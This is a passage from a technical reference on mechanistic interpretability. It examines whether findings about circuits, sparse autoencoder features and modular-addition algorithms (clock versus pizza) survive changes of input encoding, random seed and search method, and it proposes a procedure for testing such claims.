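The other task was addition modulo 113. Each hidden unit's score was the inverse of the participation ratio of its Fourier power. A unit that uses the sine and cosine of one frequency equally scores 0.5. The average score was 0.43 in networks that grokked and 0.53 in networks that learned steadily, so both kinds of network had units tuned to single frequencies. The score doesn't show whether the two kinds of network used the same frequencies.

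Compressibility differed much more. In the best case, the researchers could delete 95% of a steadily trained network's weights and lose only 5% of its accuracy. That network had largely lost its clean Fourier pattern, so the claim about equal features does not apply to it. The advantage of steady learning disappeared with larger training batches and did not appear in the spin task. How much these networks can be pruned is another reason to doubt that trained networks are minimal in the sense contravariance theory requires.

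### When an encoding washes out

Agreement between runs and agreement between encodings can require different conditions. Shi and colleagues prove conditions for agreement between runs of a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. With gradient descent alone, the hidden distances depend on the starting weights, however much data there is. Adding weight decay makes the distances agree across runs. But weight decay does not remove the effect of stretching the input, which left a factor of √3 in the two-bit example. Runs with different seeds can therefore agree perfectly under each encoding even when the encodings produce different geometries.

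Training can remove the effect of more than a rotation of the inputs. The best-established case is the deep linear network studied by Ziyin and Chuang, in which SGD with noisy labels removes the effect of any invertible linear change to the inputs. In nonlinear networks, Alleman and colleagues found that traces of the input geometry faded in deeper layers and with units whose outputs level off. An encoding has a lasting effect when it prevents the network from learning a function, as fixed circles did for many modular tasks, when there are too few examples to correct the preference it creates, or when it discards information, which training cannot restore.

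Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, switching between two contrastive objectives changes the distances but preserves their order. Gröger and colleagues observed this pattern, but several of the theory's predictions failed in networks that did not meet its assumptions.

The idea that scale itself makes representations less dependent on encoding is still a conjecture. The vision and language models in these studies differ in data, architecture and objective as well as size, and the rise in agreement may reflect better knowledge of broad categories. A direct test would be to train one architecture at several sizes on exact re-encodings of the same data, and check whether similarity across encodings approaches similarity across seeds as the models grow. Permutation notations would suit this test because each converts exactly into the others, but Kvinge trained only one model size.

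## What survives in claims about circuits and features

Similarity scores compare whole representations, but interpretability researchers usually want to make more specific claims, such as that a model contains a certain feature, uses a certain direction in its activations, or runs a certain algorithm. Before testing such a claim under a second encoding, it helps to know how much the result varies when someone repeats the analysis on the same model.

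### Different circuits from one model

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to produce some behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit a researcher finds depends on the inputs used to find it. They gave a copying task to five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target word.

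The experiment kept the models and the task the same and varied only the frequency of the words. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from the same frequency band, based on how often they occur in Pythia's training text. Word lengths were matched across the bands. A fifth condition sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The search method, ACDC, starts with every connection in the model and replaces the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from a corrupted prompt. If the output barely changes, it deletes the connection. The researchers ran three searches with fresh words for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

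The table shows the overlap between each pair of circuits, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. It also shows each circuit's accuracy on its own condition and on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
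| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Word frequency had a statistically reliable effect on which connections the search kept, but the effect was small compared with the variation between repeated searches. In the largest model, the circuits from two searches on rare words would differ almost as much as the circuits from one search on rare words and one on common words. A researcher who ran only one search on each would find two very different circuits and might conclude, without enough evidence, that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

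In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones, an asymmetry that the averages don't show. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words were larger. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, circuits again worked well across bands, but the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

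In another experiment, swapping activations between prompts from different bands made the output follow the donor prompt's target at least 94% of the time in every model above 70M parameters. Swaps within the same band gave almost the same result. However, swapping worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the activations may contain little more than the answer. This result is therefore weaker evidence that the model found the answer in the same way across bands.

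To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or using a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six models where separate tests had confirmed that the rules relied on different components, circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. The components specific to one rule did not help with the other.

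A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers score it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search deleted. In the largest model, scoring the connections common to all five conditions this way raised accuracy from about 12% to about 97%.

If a model seems to use different circuits for numbers written as digits and as words, researchers should repeat the circuit search within each format and run each circuit on the other format. Separately trained networks don't allow this direct swap, so a claim comparing them has to describe what their circuits compute.

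### Many explanations of one small network

That description may not be unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

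They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two familiar algorithms for XOR, "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a", and searching the network for units that might carry them out. A match counted as perfect if changing the matched units always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

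Some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only in connections that do nothing, so the real disagreement may be smaller than the count. But two different algorithms passed the same strict intervention test on one network, which is a problem however the circuits are counted. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

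We can sometimes rule out a description of a network by looking at its activations. In the two-unit ReLU network from the start of this reference, the first unit is active when at least one bit is +1 and the second only when both are, which matches "a or b, but not both". The other algorithm has to distinguish "a without b" from "b without a", but these inputs produce identical activations in this network, so that algorithm does not describe the hidden layer.

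### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition has produced a well-known dispute about whether two networks run different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found, places residue a on a circle at the angle θ_a = 2πka/59 and scores answer c as cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c).

The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which is

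cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) · (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2)).

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction gives half the sum of the angles. Absolute values, which ReLUs can compute, are enough to turn this into a score of approximately

|cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| · cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c).

The extra factor depends on the difference between a and b. With k = 1, it is 0.86 when they differ by 10 but only 0.03 when they differ by 29, which puts them almost opposite each other on the circle.

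Zhong and colleagues found the pizza pattern in a transformer with constant attention and the clock pattern in one with ordinary attention. After they reduced the pizza network's embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75%. They also measured how much the correct answer's score varied among input pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation across all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network, so the difference between the inputs affected that score much more in the pizza network.

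Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both networks run the same algorithm. They group hidden units by frequency and approximate each unit's total input as cos(θ_a + s) + cos(θ_b + t). This expands to

cos θ_a cos s − sin θ_a sin s + cos θ_b cos t − sin θ_b sin t.

If the two phases s and t are equal in every unit, a and b affect the group only through cos θ_a + cos θ_b and sin θ_a + sin θ_b. This pair of numbers is the sum of two points on a circle, so its possible values fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the group depends on all four sines and cosines and forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance within a frequency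 group, and the points formed a disc.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) relabels the residues separately for each frequency and reaches a similar conclusion. After relabeling, pizza units look almost identical to the simple units in the formula above, and both kinds of network appear to follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

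The shared disc is good evidence that the two networks' algorithms are not entirely unrelated, but the networks still differ. The ratios of 0.17 and 0.85 come from the networks' output scores, so they don't depend on how anyone describes the hidden layer. The remaining 1% of variance could also matter, as low-variance directions did in other networks. The networks seem to share most of their first-layer geometry but to differ in how strongly their scores depend on a − b. This could be called one algorithm or two, depending on how much detail the description includes.

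Networks that add the two embeddings differ more clearly from networks that concatenate them. Adding produced a disc, and concatenation produced a torus. Swapping a and b doesn't move a point on the disc, so the disc alone isn't enough to compute a − b, whereas the torus keeps the two inputs distinct. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat both shapes as one family because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. That is reasonable for describing how networks perform addition, but it would mislead someone who wanted to reuse the hidden layer for subtraction.

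### One computation in two sets of coordinates

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) gives an example where the computation is known in advance. The tool Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights and labels the coordinates that hold each variable. Erramilli used it to compile programs that detect an A followed by a B, and ran them on all 243 possible sequences of the chosen length.

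The full set of coordinates includes one for the finished result, "A followed by B", and a weighted sum of the full set predicts the detector perfectly. Erramilli then used only the coordinates available before the program combines the two tokens, such as "the previous token is A" and "the current token is B". A weighted sum of these explained only about half of the variance, and adding products of pairs of coordinates raised this to 100%.

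A short calculation gives the same result, that an additive prediction explains half the variance. Let x be 1 if the previous token is A and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the current token is B and 0 otherwise. With three equally common symbols, x and y each equal 1 a third of the time. The best additive prediction of xy is x/3 + y/3 − 1/9, which has a variance of 4/81, while xy has a variance of 8/81.

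The program was the same in both cases, so the claim "this model combines its inputs additively" partly describes the chosen coordinates, while "the output depends on whether B directly follows A" is true in either set of coordinates. Erramilli confirmed this by erasing the detector's coordinates just before the output, after which the output no longer indicated whether the pattern was present. Rebuilding the coordinates from a weighted sum restored about 55% of the variance in the output, and rebuilding them with the products restored all of it.

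### Features that depend on the random seed

An ordinary language model does not come with a labelled set of coordinates, so many researchers train a sparse autoencoder to find one and treat each direction it learns as a feature. The features it learns depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder learned 16,384 features and used at most 64 at a time.

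A feature counted as reappearing in another run if the direction it adds to the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in the other run. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter rule that also compares the directions used to detect each feature and requires both comparisons to pair the same features. The stable share could well be lower under that rule.

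The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

| Type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK (trained for several limits at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps the strongest features) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

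More training did not solve the problem. The unstable share of TopK features levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Removing unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments.

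Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many features are unstable because their directions are chosen arbitrarily within a region common to all runs. In a synthetic test with 32 dimensions, they created 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also fitted those of other runs well. This overlap is less striking than it first appears, because the features occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance on average.

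A plausible explanation of a feature cannot replace this test. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, yet automatic interpretation could still give the features high scores.

### A test procedure

These results suggest a way to test whether a mechanistic claim depends on the encoding.

1. State the claim without naming a unit, a principal component or anything else that an equivalent network could arrange differently. Specify which inputs the claim covers and what result would refute it.
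2. Retrain the network with a second encoding that keeps all the information. Use several seeds, keep the output format the same, and check that both versions learn the task. The change also has to be one that training can notice, so renaming one-hot tokens would not do.
3. Compare the results with the usual baselines: shuffled inputs, the raw encodings, untrained networks and other seeds.
4. Intervene on the proposed feature in both networks. Write down the expected outputs first, and make equally large changes in other directions for comparison.
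5. Check the networks' behaviour on new inputs, especially where rival explanations predict different answers.

A claim that fails in the retrained network may still be true of the original one. The researcher has learned that the mechanism depends on the encoding and not only on the task.

### "This model represents numbers on a circle"

The claim that a model represents numbers on a circle could mean that a plot of the embeddings looks circular, that a linear readout can recover each number's angle, or that the model calculates with those angles. Zhong and colleagues tested something close to the first meaning. For each of the first four principal components of the embedding table, they calculated the share of Fourier power at the strongest frequency, and they called a network circular if the average share was at least 99.5%. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that had solved the task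 met this threshold, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

However, the score depends on the choice of coordinates. If a network has two circles with equal variance, principal component analysis can return any mixture of them. An equal mixture of two waves scores only 50%, so some networks may have failed the test even though their circles were intact.

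A better version of the claim would be: "For some period T, a linear map sends the activations for each number n to the point at angle 2πn/T, including numbers not used to fit the map. Turning that point by 2πm/T makes the model answer as if n were n + m." Testing on unseen numbers is essential because, with 59 numbers and 128 dimensions, a linear map can usually fit any arrangement of the numbers, so a perfect fit on the numbers used to choose the map is not evidence of a circle. The claim should also allow for several circles, since networks tend to use more than one frequency.

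For the second encoding, the researcher could write each residue as two decimal digits and keep the 59 possible answers as single tokens. The researcher would then look for a circle in a layer where the network has combined the digits. A ring of last digits with period 10 would not count, because it could come from the encoding and doesn't fit addition modulo 59. If both sets of networks formed suitable circles but with different periods, the general claim would survive, but not a claim about one particular period. Zhong and colleagues used only one encoding, so their results don't show which claims would survive.

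The baselines rule out simpler explanations. The map should fail when the numbers are in random order, and it should work much better on trained networks than on untrained ones. If the encoding already consists of sines and cosines, finding a circle is only weak evidence that training produced it.

Zhong and colleagues tested the circles by deleting everything else from the embeddings. With only one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4% and the clock network reached 100%. These results show that the circles carry most of what the networks need. Rotating the circles would test the angles more directly, but the researcher would have to rotate all of them by matching amounts, because any circle left alone would still push the output towards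 the old answer.

The most useful new inputs are pairs absent from the training data whose members lie nearly opposite each other on one of the network's circles. For these pairs, the pizza formula predicts weak evidence from that circle, while the clock formula does not.

For pretrained language models, the evidence is more mixed. The digit circles that Levy and Geva found under two different tokenizers are a rough version of the second step, but interventions on them rarely had exactly the intended effect. Llama 3.1 8B also doesn't seem to calculate with its circle of months. The evidence that the angles can be read from these models is therefore stronger than the evidence that the models calculate with them.

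### What interventions settle

A successful intervention shows that the output depends on the component the researcher changed, for the inputs tested, but it doesn't show what that component does. Hu and colleagues give an example from songbirds. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The immediate effect occurs partly because the silencing disturbs other regions.

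A failed intervention can also mislead, because another component may take over. Erramilli measured this in GPT-2 small with prompts that make the model choose between two names. Removing the main group of attention heads that supports the right name reduced that name's lead in output score by 0.46, and removing a backup group reduced it by 0.35. Removing both reduced it by 1.87, compared with the 0.81 expected if the effects added up. Someone who tested only the backup group would have greatly underestimated its importance.

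Results also depend on what replaces a deleted signal. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used signals from corrupted prompts, circuits did slightly better on the word frequencies used to find them. This advantage disappeared when they used zeros, although the larger models then performed so badly that there was little performance left to measure. Zeros can also create states that never occur naturally. In one of Erramilli's compiled programs, erasing the detector set both "true" and "false" to zero, and the output became worse than a constant guess.

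Even a perfect set of interventions may not identify a single algorithm, as the 159 matches in the XOR network show. Méloux and colleagues point out that this matters less if the explanation only has to predict or control the model, since several explanations can do that equally well. It matters more for someone who wants to know how the model will behave outside the tested conditions, because the explanations may disagree there. The best response is to find an input or intervention for which they predict different outputs.

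### Models that nobody can retrain

Retraining a frontier language model with a second tokenizer is too expensive for almost any interpretability study. The closest substitute is to change the form of the input to the existing model, such as by writing 417 in words or splitting it into different valid tokens. Researchers should first check that the model still gives the right answers, because it may fail on an unfamiliar format. If a claim about a circuit or feature holds across formats, that is evidence for the claim in this model, although using the same weights makes agreement more likely. It can't show what the model would have learned from another encoding.

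Training small models with each encoding shows whether the encoding can produce the pattern in question, although a larger model might behave differently. Public models with different tokenizers provide another, less controlled comparison.

Repeating the analysis takes much less computing power than repeating the training. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three circuit searches, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the connections that most searches find. Their 75 circuits for the copying task still took about 736 GPU-hours. Researchers can check sparse autoencoders the same way by training them with several seeds.

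A researcher can also rewrite a model's weights so that its internal coordinates change but its outputs do not, for example by applying the same rotation to an attention head's queries and keys. If a finding disappears when the analysis is repeated on the rewritten model, it depended on the choice of coordinates. This check requires no training, but it doesn't test the effect of the input encoding. If none of the other checks is possible, the researcher should report the model, the tokenizer and the kinds of input on which the claim was tested.
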